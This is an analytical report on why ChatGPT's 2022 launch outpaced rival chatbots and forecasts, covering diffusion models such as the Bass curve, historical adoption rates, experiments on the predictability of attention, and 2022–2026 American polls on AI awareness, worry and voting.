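Several companies had large language models in 2022. The table compares ChatGPT with the products most similar to it in ability or form.

| Product | Date | Access | Price | Interface | Tuned for conversation | Known users | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 interface and Playground | June 2020 | Developers, with a waiting list until November 2021 | Pay per use | Code, or a test page | No; later versions followed instructions | Over 300 applications by March 2021 | About 4 million developers by 2025, by Turley's estimate |
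| Google's LaMDA | Announced 2021 | Small test groups from August 2022 | Free | Test app with set activities | Yes | No public count | Google used it in its first public chatbot in 2023 |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Everyone from September | Paid, with some free use | Web page that turns text into images | No | Over 3 million by November 2022 | OpenAI built its successor into ChatGPT |
| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Adults in the United States | Free | Web chat | Yes | 70,000 conversations in the first days | Meta used the conversations to train a successor |
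| Anthropic's first Claude | Summer 2022 | None outside tests | None | Chat | Yes | None | Anthropic released a version in March 2023 |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | Everyone | Free | Web chat with invented characters | Yes | No reliable count for 2022 | Became known for companion characters |
| Meta's Galactica | November 2022 | Everyone | Free | Web page for scientific text | No | No public count | Meta withdrew the demo after three days |
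| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Everyone in supported countries | Free | Web chat | Yes | A million in five days | More than a billion users |

The most informative comparison is between ChatGPT and OpenAI's own programming interface, because both offered much the same model. Developers built products on the interface in 2022, before ChatGPT launched, but none reached anything like ChatGPT's scale, which suggests that a capable model was not enough for mass adoption.

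Other developers, however, had to pay OpenAI for each use and overcome its wariness of open-ended applications. Altman put the computing cost of ChatGPT at "single-digit cents" per interaction. At 3 cents, ten interactions each for a million people would cost $300,000, which a small company with no revenue could hardly give away. OpenAI could, because its investors were willing to cover large losses. Kahn reports that the company projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of about $545 million. Free access was therefore a bigger part of the packaging than the web page with a text box, which any competent programmer could have made in a weekend. Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*, the podcast's page for the Turley interview, also describes the lack of a waiting list as one of the accidental decisions that changed history.

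BlenderBot 3 was released almost four months before ChatGPT, and it was also free and used through a text box. It was about as large as GPT-3, and Meta had tuned it on more than 20,000 conversations between people and chatbots, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Within days, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the chatbot repeated antisemitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Such replies were rare, but there were enough of them for a news story. In feedback on 260,000 messages, users flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, or fewer than 300.

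Meta counted 70,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3 in roughly the first three days. This was far less use than ChatGPT later received, but close to what OpenAI's employees expected for their own product. A free chatbot from a famous company had just attracted a few tens of thousands of people, and they reasonably guessed that theirs would do about the same.

Behrooz and colleagues paid 40 Americans $100 each to chat with a version of Meta's bot for 10 to 20 minutes and then discuss it. The participants found it very friendly and fairly informative, but on average they rated their likelihood of seeking another conversation at only about 3 out of 5. The half who saw a simple abstract face on the screen rated the bot more favourably on all but one measure, even though most of them said the face hadn't affected them. With 20 people in each group, many of the individual differences could be due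 to chance. But everyone used the same model, so the study is a cleaner test of presentation than any comparison between companies. However, it measured what people thought after a paid session, not whether they came back.

Meta's Galactica failed two weeks before ChatGPT's launch because it made things up, as ChatGPT also did. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers and said it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists quickly found the errors, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. She also said that Galactica invented less than other models did. She was defending her company's product, so her claim deserves some suspicion, but the audience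 plausibly mattered more than the error rate, because an invented reference is a serious fault in a tool for scientists and a minor one in a chatbot used to write comic verse.

Modest labeling can't explain why ChatGPT took off and Meta's two products did not. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it got facts wrong, but Meta also called its products research demos and made BlenderBot's users confirm that they understood it might say untrue or offensive things.

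Character.AI suggests that a free chat page was not enough for a product to take off. Former Google engineers who had worked on LaMDA opened it to the public, for free, more than two months before ChatGPT. But it offered characters to talk to rather than help with homework or code. Schulman similarly describes LaMDA as a model that was really good at chat and that people would use for fun, but that couldn't help him rewrite his code. A chatbot that offers both conversation and practical help has more potential users and gives them more reasons to return.

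Eight products are too few to show whether ChatGPT won because it was free, open to everyone, conversational and useful for many things. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the table contains at most eight of those combinations. The products also differ in ability, which nobody measured on a common scale with ordinary users, and a model as large as GPT-3 isn't necessarily as good as GPT-3.5. Luck also plays a part in any product's success.

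Knowing which product won also affects the choice of columns. BlenderBot 3 could search the web and remember what a user had told it in earlier conversations, while ChatGPT at launch could do neither and didn't keep a history of past chats. If BlenderBot had taken off instead, a table like this would have columns for search and memory, and BlenderBot's success would look just as easy to explain. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports that people preferred the successor, BlenderBot 3x, to the original, so Meta did get the improvement it had said it wanted from the demo.

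### Did the model cross a threshold?

A rival explanation is that packaging mattered much less. Perhaps chatbots were too unreliable to be worth using until GPT-3.5, and any decent chat page with a model that good would have taken off. Schulman partly agrees. He credits ease of use, but also suggests that ChatGPT was "maybe slightly above threshold" because it made things up less than earlier models.

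A reliability threshold would explain why a small improvement on benchmarks accompanied a huge change in use. If each person finds a chatbot worth using only above some level of reliability, and most people's levels are close together, a slight improvement can make a model worth using for nearly all of them at once. A threshold would also explain the lukewarm ratings for BlenderBot 3 and the public's low interest in the 2020 version of GPT-3.

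Developers had models of nearly the same quality for at least six months before the launch without producing a comparable hit, which is the strongest evidence against the view that ChatGPT took off because it crossed a threshold of reliability. A defender can fairly reply that those developers couldn't afford to offer a free chatbot, but this concedes that price and access mattered. The view also has trouble explaining the speed of adoption. Most people who signed up in the first five days had never used ChatGPT, so they were responding to what others showed them rather than directly to its reliability. People share the most striking replies rather than the average ones, and BlenderBot's users shared its worst. A model's quality does affect which replies circulate, so the threshold may have worked through word of mouth, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from one based on attention.

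A good model and open access may both have been necessary. Few people try a model that is available only through a programming interface, even if it is good, and those who try a poor model on an open page don't stay. The number of active users depends on these factors multiplied together, so a low value for either keeps the total low. This explanation fits all eight products, but so would many others, because anyone can say afterwards that a failed product was below the quality threshold. To test the idea properly, someone would have had to choose a measure of quality and set the threshold before the launch.

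Brockman came closest to doing so. He and his colleagues were sure that GPT-4 would change the world, and they released ChatGPT partly to get the servers and software ready for it. In effect, he had set the threshold one model too high. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have attracted a mass audience anyway, the people at OpenAI whose estimates of user numbers were off by a factor of ten or more misjudged the timing by a few months.

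## Past technologies and diffusion models: what would they have predicted?

OpenAI's employees judged ChatGPT's prospects mostly by earlier chatbots, which few people had wanted. A forecaster who used the early years of the internet instead would have predicted about half the actual number of Americans using generative AI in 2024. But they would have needed to know that a mass-market product was coming at the end of 2022, and most other historical comparisons give figures several times too low.

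### S-curves and adoption lags

A successful technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. A few people take it up early, growth speeds up as it becomes familiar, and then growth slows because few potential users remain. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this approach to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 studied the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The standard version is the logistic curve:

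**share using it at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))**

The ceiling is the share that ends up using the technology, b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is fastest when use reaches half the ceiling.

Economists have two main explanations for the S-curve. Potential users may differ in size, skills or income, so the technology becomes worthwhile for some before others. Or they may learn from those who already use it, so that adoption spreads much like an infection. Both explanations produce an S-curve, so the curve alone can't show that adoption spread by word of mouth. Measures that include how heavily people use a technology usually don't follow an S-curve, so the curve is no guide to hours of use either.

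The curve begins only once a technology arrives in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long that took for 15 technologies in 166 countries, inferring the arrival dates from how use grew over time. Use grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens, so a country where it is still growing steeply, after allowing for income, must have started later. By this method, the United States began adopting steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after its first steamboat patent. Argentina followed in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

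The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, or 45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. Lags have shrunk for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies and found average lags of 14 years for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure makes adoption look faster than it was, because it counts people within reach of a network whether or not they use it.

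This trend can't be extended far. If the lag was 14 years for computers, which Fink and colleagues date to 1973, and fell by 4.3 years per decade, it would reach zero for inventions of about 2006 and be negative for ChatGPT. The trend did loosely suggest that generative AI would arrive nearly everywhere at once, and Liu and Wang (2025) found that it reached almost all economies within 16 months of ChatGPT's release. But a technology can arrive in a country and have few users there, so adoption lags don't predict what share of people will be using it two years later.

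### The trend for household technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* comes closer to answering that question, using data on the share of American households with technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwaves. Among technologies that reached 70% of households, the time needed to reach that share fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 13 years to reach 70%.

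Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months later. Early adoption was probably even faster than this estimate, which Epoch AI inferred from web traffic. A survey that Bick and colleagues cite found that 18% of American adults used ChatGPT at least weekly in April 2024, 17 months after the launch.

In the household data, adoption has sped up only in its later stages. The time to reach the first 10% hasn't fallen, so these data gave forecasters no reason to expect the quick start that surprised people. The marketing lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* likewise give 6 to 10 years as the usual time before sales of a new product take off.

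Epoch AI also left the internet, the most relevant precedent, out of its trend because the data ended in 2005, before the internet had reached 70% of households.

### Computers, the internet and generative AI

Bick and colleagues made the comparison directly, with nearly the same survey questions for each technology. They counted years from the first mass-market product.

| Technology | Start date | Overall use | Use at work | Use outside work |
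|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 20% after three years | 25% in 1984 | 5% in 1984 |
| Internet | April 1995 | 20% after two years | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | About 40% after two years | 27% in 2024 | 34% in 2024 |

The internet took about five years to reach the adoption level that generative AI reached in two, and computers took about twelve, according to Bick and colleagues. The internet passed 60% adoption in about its seventh year, while generative AI did so in half that time. Part of the gap may arise because the early internet figures include children and pensioners, while the others cover only adults aged 18 to 64.

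At work, generative AI had spread about as fast as the computer. The later revision of the survey puts it somewhat ahead, at 31% to 33% of workers in the second half of 2024. The big difference is outside work, and NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) also names use at home as a key reason for the faster overall rate. Survey wording can hardly explain this sevenfold gap, though it exaggerates it a little, because the 1984 survey asked about using a computer "at home" and the new one asks about any use outside the job, including on a phone in the street.

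A forecaster who used the computer as a precedent would have predicted the adoption of generative AI at work almost correctly, but would have been badly wrong about its adoption outside work.

David Deming, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that he asks people to guess the overall figure before he reveals it. His colleagues, whom he calls "aging academics", tend to guess too low, and his students guess too high. People seem to judge by those around them even when the technology is already in use. Few professional forecasters are undergraduates, so they may have guessed too low for the same reason.

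### When did the clock start?

All these comparisons depend on the start dates, and Bick and colleagues say they chose theirs partly based on ChatGPT's answers. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. If we count from that year, computers took seven years to reach 20%, which widens generative AI's lead.

Counting from GPT-3's release in June 2020 removes most of generative AI's lead over the internet. Generative AI would then have taken just over four years to reach about 40% adoption, against about five for the internet. Epoch AI considers this objection and points out that starting from GPT-3 adds only about two years to the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users, and the total is still shorter than the household trend implies. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-3 began as a closed test for developers. The matching start date for the internet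 would be some time before 1995, when it didn't yet carry commercial traffic.

November 2022 is the fairer starting date, but nobody could have known it in advance. Bick and colleagues chose the IBM PC because it sold more than a million units, and ChatGPT because it was the first generative AI model "to eventually sell at least one million subscriptions". Both starting dates therefore depend on later sales. The internet's history was a good guide to how fast people would adopt a successful product, but not to when that product would launch. A forecaster in 2021 could have used the internet's adoption curve to predict 20% use in August 2024, but only by assuming a successful launch in 2022. With a launch in early 2024, the same curve would have given a few per cent.

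### The Bass model

Marketing researchers have a standard tool for such forecasts. Frank Bass introduced it in 1969 and used it to predict the spread of colour television, as *Too Human to Model* (2025) recounts. In the model, people who haven't yet adopted a product do so at a yearly rate of p + qF, where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have it. The number p stands for uptake independent of other users, for example through advertising. The number q stands for uptake driven by other users, through word of mouth or imitation. Starting from zero, this gives

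**F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))**

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications of these models. Forecasters usually take averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 from this literature. With these values, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year at the start. Once half of them have the product, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year.

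August 2024 was about 1.75 years after ChatGPT's launch. With the classic averages, (p + q)t is 0.41 × 1.75 = 0.7175, and e^−0.7175 is 0.488. F is then (1 − 0.488) / (1 + 12.67 × 0.488), or about 7%. If everyone eventually adopts, the classic curve gives about 7% of adults, but Bick and colleagues measured 44.6%. The curve wouldn't reach that level until about six years after the launch, near the end of 2028.

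If anything, the classic averages make past adoption look faster than it was, because researchers commonly start measuring in the year when sales reach 1% to 3% of their eventual peak or total. This leaves out any slow years before that. For generative AI, it would have left out the two and a half years when only developers used GPT-3.

The same averages would have predicted first-week use better than OpenAI's betting pool did. With a market of one billion people, they give about 400,000 users after five days, four times the highest bet. But the estimate is proportional to the assumed market size, so a market of 10 million gives only about 4,000. To get the higher figure, a forecaster would have had to assume that a research preview had a billion potential users, which is most of the success the model was supposed to predict.

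### Fitting the curve to early data

A forecaster in August 2024 who fitted the model to the new survey, instead of using the averages, could have reproduced the measured share by raising either p to about 0.25 or q to about 2.36 and leaving the other unchanged. The higher p implies that people come to AI largely by themselves, while the higher q implies that they copy each other at a very high rate. The two versions also give different forecasts of future adoption.

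| Version, with a ceiling of everyone | p | q | After 1.75 years | After 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic averages | 0.03 | 0.38 | 7% | 19% |
| More independent uptake | 0.25 | 0.38 | 44% | 76% |
| More imitation | 0.03 | 2.36 | 45% | 98% |
| No imitation at all | 0.337 | 0 | 45% | 69% |
| Measured by Bick and colleagues | | | 44.6% | 61.8% |

Any Bass model that fits adoption in 2024 overshoots it in 2026, whatever the values of p and q. In the model, the rate at which non-users adopt can rise as the product spreads but can never fall. In the first 1.75 years, 44.6% of all adults took up generative AI. The model therefore predicts that at least 44.6% of the remaining adults would do so in the next 1.75 years, bringing the total to at least 69%. Only about 31% of them did.

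The obvious way to fix the model is to lower its ceiling. The model fits both measurements only if the ceiling is at most about 73% of adults, which means more than a quarter would never use generative AI. Even then, the model implies that growth is nearly over, with use rising by between four and five points in the year after May 2026, compared with ten points the year before. The ceiling looks more like a by-product of the formula than evidence of how many Americans will eventually use generative AI.

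The Bass model may also have overshot because it counts everyone who has ever adopted generative AI, including those who have since stopped, while the survey counts only current users.

The better explanation is probably that the model treats all non-users alike. Workers with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use generative AI for their job in 2024, and there are similar gaps by age. The keenest people adopted it first, so the remaining non-users were more reluctant, and their rate of adoption fell even while total adoption kept rising.

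More data from the first two years would have helped choose between the versions. In February 2024, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Bick and colleagues. The version with more independent uptake fits better, giving 31% for that date, while the version with more imitation gives 17%. Other users may still have mattered, because people who read about ChatGPT in a newspaper count as independent in the model, even if the newspaper covered it because so many others had signed up.

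This problem with early data is well known in marketing research. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, and that the estimate of q tends to fall as later data come in. A forecaster can't simply correct for this, because the estimates sometimes drift the other way. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* used 12 real data sets and a model in which people differ in their readiness to adopt. When adoption has a longer tail than the Bass model allows, the estimates of p and the ceiling fall and the estimate of q rises. Generative AI, with its fast start and slower growth since, looks more like this second pattern.

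A single survey result can't determine the model's three unknowns (p, q and the ceiling).

### Published fits

Bass fits to the public's use of generative AI are hard to find. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives q = 0.8 for "voice and AI input" and calls this extraordinarily high by historical standards. But it takes the figure from a work dated 2022, which can hardly describe the uptake of ChatGPT, released on 30 November that year. Even with this q, the classic p gives only 11% adoption after 1.75 years and 38% after 3.5.

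*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists only a few quantitative models of AI's spread, and none of them fits the Bass model to the number of people using a chatbot. One applies the Bass model to AI patents. Another covers more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. A third covers an American higher education institution, where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. If that means adoption moves along the classic Bass curve 2.34 times as fast, it still reaches only 24% after 1.75 years.

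The closest example is an S-curve for adoption by firms. Epoch AI fitted it to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, when nearly 40% of American businesses appeared to be paying for AI products, and projected a share of about 80% by 2028. Epoch AI calls the fit naive and suspects that Ramp's customers adopt AI earlier than other businesses. It is also very hard to estimate where adoption will level off from data that only reach about 40%.

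### Phones, browsers and accounts

The historical base rates came mostly from things that somebody had to manufacture, deliver and install. In the 1980s, using a computer at home meant buying an expensive machine. In the 1990s, getting online meant buying a modem and paying for a subscription. By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and most people had a phone with a browser and had signed up for websites dozens of times. ChatGPT was free, and anyone who could write a text message could start using it. Deming calls computers and internet access the "base layers" on which generative AI sits. Easy access, one of the five factors that make up a count of users, had severely limited the spread of earlier technologies but was almost no limit on generative AI.

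The split between home and work supports this explanation. Employers paid for office computers in 1984, so the price kept few workers from using one, and generative AI spread at work at about the same pace. Households had to buy their own computers, and generative AI spread much faster at home. But cost isn't the only difference. A home computer in 1984 had few connections and few uses for most families, while a chatbot could help with homework right away. Employers may also have slowed generative AI at work through rules about private data. Bick and colleagues add that equal adoption at work doesn't imply equal benefits, because people will try something free even if it helps them only a little.

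Differences between countries are consistent with this. Liu and Wang found that use of generative AI was strongly correlated with digital infrastructure, and that low-income economies produced less than 1% of the traffic. Use was also higher where more people were young or fluent in English, so infrastructure doesn't explain all of the variation.

If phones and a zero price were what mattered, other free apps should also have spread quickly, and a few did. Reuters, using figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, compared with two months for ChatGPT. Epoch AI names two plausible exceptions to ChatGPT's record, the game Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads. Pokémon Go's 100 million were downloads, which are easier to get than monthly users. Threads had an even better starting point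 than ChatGPT, because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts, but it came out in 2023, too late to inform forecasts made in 2022. Forecasters did have Pokémon Go and TikTok as precedents, which showed that a free product on existing phones could reach 100 million people in well under a year.

Existing phones, browsers and accounts explain why ChatGPT could spread so fast once people wanted it, but they wouldn't have helped forecasters pick it out beforehand. Nearly every free app of the past decade had the same infrastructure to build on, and most attracted hardly anyone. The chatbot BlenderBot 3 had it too in August 2022, but didn't spread the way ChatGPT did.

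A forecaster who used free apps as the precedent in November 2022 might, to use invented numbers, have given ChatGPT a 2% chance of reaching 100 million users within a year and a 98% chance of getting fewer than a million. The outcome she thought most likely would have been as wrong as the guesses of OpenAI's employees. But she would have considered 100 million users possible, and might have suggested getting more servers in case it happened.

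## Experiments and polls on attention: could the surge have been foreseen?

Whether a forecaster could have distinguished ChatGPT from the free apps that never became popular depends on how predictable attention is. "Attention" can mean how many people have heard of a product, how much journalists report on it, or how many voters name it as a political problem. Awareness and news coverage increase each other, and research on songs and social media posts suggests that nobody can forecast either precisely for a single product before its launch. Political concern about AI followed a different path and had more to do with data centers than with chatbots.

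### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Nobody can rerun November 2022 to see whether ChatGPT would take off again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts, of Columbia University, found a way to do this with songs. Their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, describes a website they built where 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose which songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

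The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Those in a world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and received a random mix of visitors. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in all eight.

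In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the other, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, so popularity was much harder to overlook.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the ranked list widened the gap between hits and flops. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another would have a difference of six percentage points. On average, these differences were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, and they grew with the ranked list.

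Quality still mattered. The songs the independent group liked best never did very badly, and the ones it liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song could become a modest success or a huge hit. So even someone who knew in advance that ChatGPT was the best chatbot available would have struggled to predict how many users it would get.

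Salganik and colleagues suspect that experts fail to predict hits because people copy each other, not because the experts are poor judges. This excuses OpenAI's employees for a wrong best guess, but it also means that forecasters should allow for a very wide range of outcomes, and the employees' highest bet was a tenth of the actual number. However, the betting pool recorded only single guesses, so the employees may have been less sure than their bets suggest.

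### How much do rich data help?

A forecaster with more information than a song title might do better. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tested this by trying to predict how often people would pass on each of 852 million tweets containing links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They used only information available before each tweet was posted. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the final week.

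They scored the forecasts by the share of the variation in retweets they explained, from 0% for guessing the average every time to 100% for perfect forecasts. Forecasts based on the content scored under 5%, even when they included how earlier tweets of the same link had done. Those based on basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, scored close to 20%. Adding the average number of retweets of the user's last 200 tweets raised the score to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete data. That average alone scored almost as high as all the information combined.

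Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the rest is chance. All their data might lack the same important fact, so this isn't proof, and they accept that better information could raise the score. They also discuss an earlier model whose forecasts were almost exactly right on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, so a forecaster can know how often hits occur without being able to pick them.

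If products behave like tweets, forecasters should look at how a company's last release did. OpenAI's last major release, DALL·E 2, gained at least 160,000 users a week in the weeks after it opened to everyone, more than the highest bet on ChatGPT's first week. But the same rule would have favoured Meta, whose apps had a far larger audience than anything OpenAI had made, and Meta's free chatbot never became popular.

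The researchers also simulated a network similar to Twitter, in which a post spreads like an infection. Its appeal is the average number of new people to whom each person passes it on, which epidemiologists call R. In the simplest version of such a model, as long as R is below 1,

**expected number of people reached = 1 ÷ (1 − R)**

A post with an R of 0.90 reaches 10 people on average, one with an R of 0.95 reaches 20, and one with an R of 0.99 reaches 100. Somebody who slightly underestimates a post's appeal, at 0.95 instead of 0.99, will therefore forecast a fifth of its true average audience. If R is above 1, the post can keep spreading until there is nobody left to reach. In their simulations, Martin and colleagues got much more accurate forecasts only when they knew the appeal exactly and it hardly varied between posts.

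Forecasting gets easier once something has started to spread. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied photos that people were already sharing on Facebook. They could predict well whether a photo would keep spreading, and their predictions of its further growth improved as they observed more shares. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and object that it doesn't explain how to make a hit, since it amounts to saying that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today."

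By 5 December 2022, anyone could see that ChatGPT had a million sign-ups, but to foresee the surge they would still have needed to expect growth to speed up. At a million sign-ups every five days, ChatGPT would have reached about 6 million in a month, roughly a tenth of what UBS later estimated for its first month.

### Some product, but which one?

A forecaster who gives each of twenty AI products a 5% chance of mass success would bet against every one. But if the products succeed or fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, they would tend to fail together, for instance if the public didn't like talking to machines, so the chance is lower than 64% but still far above 5%.

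The song experiment supports the idea that luck decided which AI product broke through and when, but it can't show that a breakthrough was coming. Its visitors had come to hear music, so some song had to finish first, whereas the public could have ignored every AI product. Evidence of demand had to come from elsewhere, such as DALL·E 2's 3 million users or the 10 million people already using chatbots in China. On that evidence, a mass-market AI product within several years was a reasonable forecast in autumn 2022. The date was much harder to forecast because it depended on decisions inside a few companies, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back the chatbot it had that summer.

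Songs and posts are also an imperfect guide to how people adopt a useful tool. People in the experiment took part once and couldn't discuss the songs with each other. Someone who uses a chatbot for work finds out within days whether its code runs or its letters need rewriting, and stops if they aren't good enough, however popular it is. Quality should therefore matter more and luck less as time passes. The 48 songs were also close substitutes, while ChatGPT had few free rivals with the same abilities. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expect marketing and media attention to influence people far more than the experiment's download counts did, which would make real launches less predictable than the songs.

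ChatGPT's first week was probably a lot like a song chart, but the number of people using any chatbot in 2026 is probably much less like one. If Anthropic had released its chatbot first, ChatGPT might have far fewer users today, but the total number of chatbot users might not be very different.

### How many people had heard of it?

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center asked people how much they had "heard or read" about AI, and it has repeated the question since. The answers reflect news coverage as well as conversation. The results are in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

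| Survey date | Heard or read a lot about AI | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 3% |

The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points between each of the first four surveys and then almost stopped rising, with no sudden jump. In December 2022, 85% had already heard at least a little about AI in general, so the question was poorly suited to detecting the arrival of one new product.

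Pew's question about how often people interact with AI is even less sensitive. In December 2022, 28% of adults thought they did so at least several times a day. In August 2024, 27% did, although ChatGPT had gained hundreds of millions of users worldwide in between. Many respondents in 2022 were presumably thinking of voice assistants or film recommendations. A forecaster could have correctly predicted almost no change on this measure and still missed the surge.

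Polls that asked about ChatGPT by name show the surge. By July 2023, less than eight months after the launch, about 72% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 18% had used it. By early 2025, 80% had heard of it and 34% had used it. Use had nearly doubled, while awareness had grown by only about a tenth. Most of the increase in use came from a rise in the share of people aware of ChatGPT who had tried it, from 25% to about 42%.

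These figures are only approximate. The share who had heard nothing of ChatGPT rose from 27% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in the survey of February and March 2024. Millions of Americans are unlikely to have forgotten about it in that time, so some of the difference probably comes from who answered each survey.

By February 2026, only 13% had heard nothing about AI chatbots, but 51% didn't use one. Among these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, while 29% said they didn't know how to use one. More publicity would have had little effect on most of them.

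### Did people become more worried?

Few polls asked the same question about worry before and after ChatGPT's launch. Ipsos did, in a survey of many countries that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces. The share who agreed that products using AI made them nervous was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The list of countries changed over the years, which may explain part of the 13-point jump from 2022 to 2023. But if the jump is real, nervousness rose quickly around the time of the launch and then stayed level while use multiplied. Meanwhile, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

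In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Adults under 30 were unusually relaxed about AI in 2024, when 27% gave this answer, but by 2026 they were more negative than average, at 47%.

Until 2025, people grew steadily more comfortable with AI as they became more familiar with it, but in 2026 their worry grew along with their use. A forecaster who expected either pattern to hold throughout would have been wrong for part of the period.

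### AI among voters' issues

Worry about AI makes it a political issue only if people care about it when they vote. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a good test, because nearly half of American adults were using chatbots by then. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important for their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35% named AI, far fewer than named the economy, the cost of living, health care or the war with Iran. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters in the same poll wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for Congress, about as many as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration.

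In an April poll for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI runs. The table compares the results for AI with those for another issue in the same poll.

| Who answered | Question | Another issue | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
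| Adults, AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for their vote | Economy, 85% | AI, 35% |
| Registered voters, AP-NORC, October | High priority for the next Congress | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% | New laws on AI, about 40% |
| Registered voters, Gallup, October | Extremely important to their vote for Congress | Situation in Iran, 47% | Building data centres, 30% |
| Senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News, April | Will be among voters' top three issues | Inflation and living costs, 93% | AI and data centres, 6% |

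How highly AI ranks as a political issue depends heavily on the wording of the question. AI does quite well when people can name as many issues as they like, but when they can name only one, they have to choose it over every other issue. In the Associated Press's election-day poll of voters, about four in ten said that the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left at most about three in ten for everything else, including health care, immigration and the war. Like a forecast of "adoption", a forecast about AI as a political issue is therefore almost meaningless without the exact question.

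### Forty votes out of forty-one

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and opposed the data centres in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 successful measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

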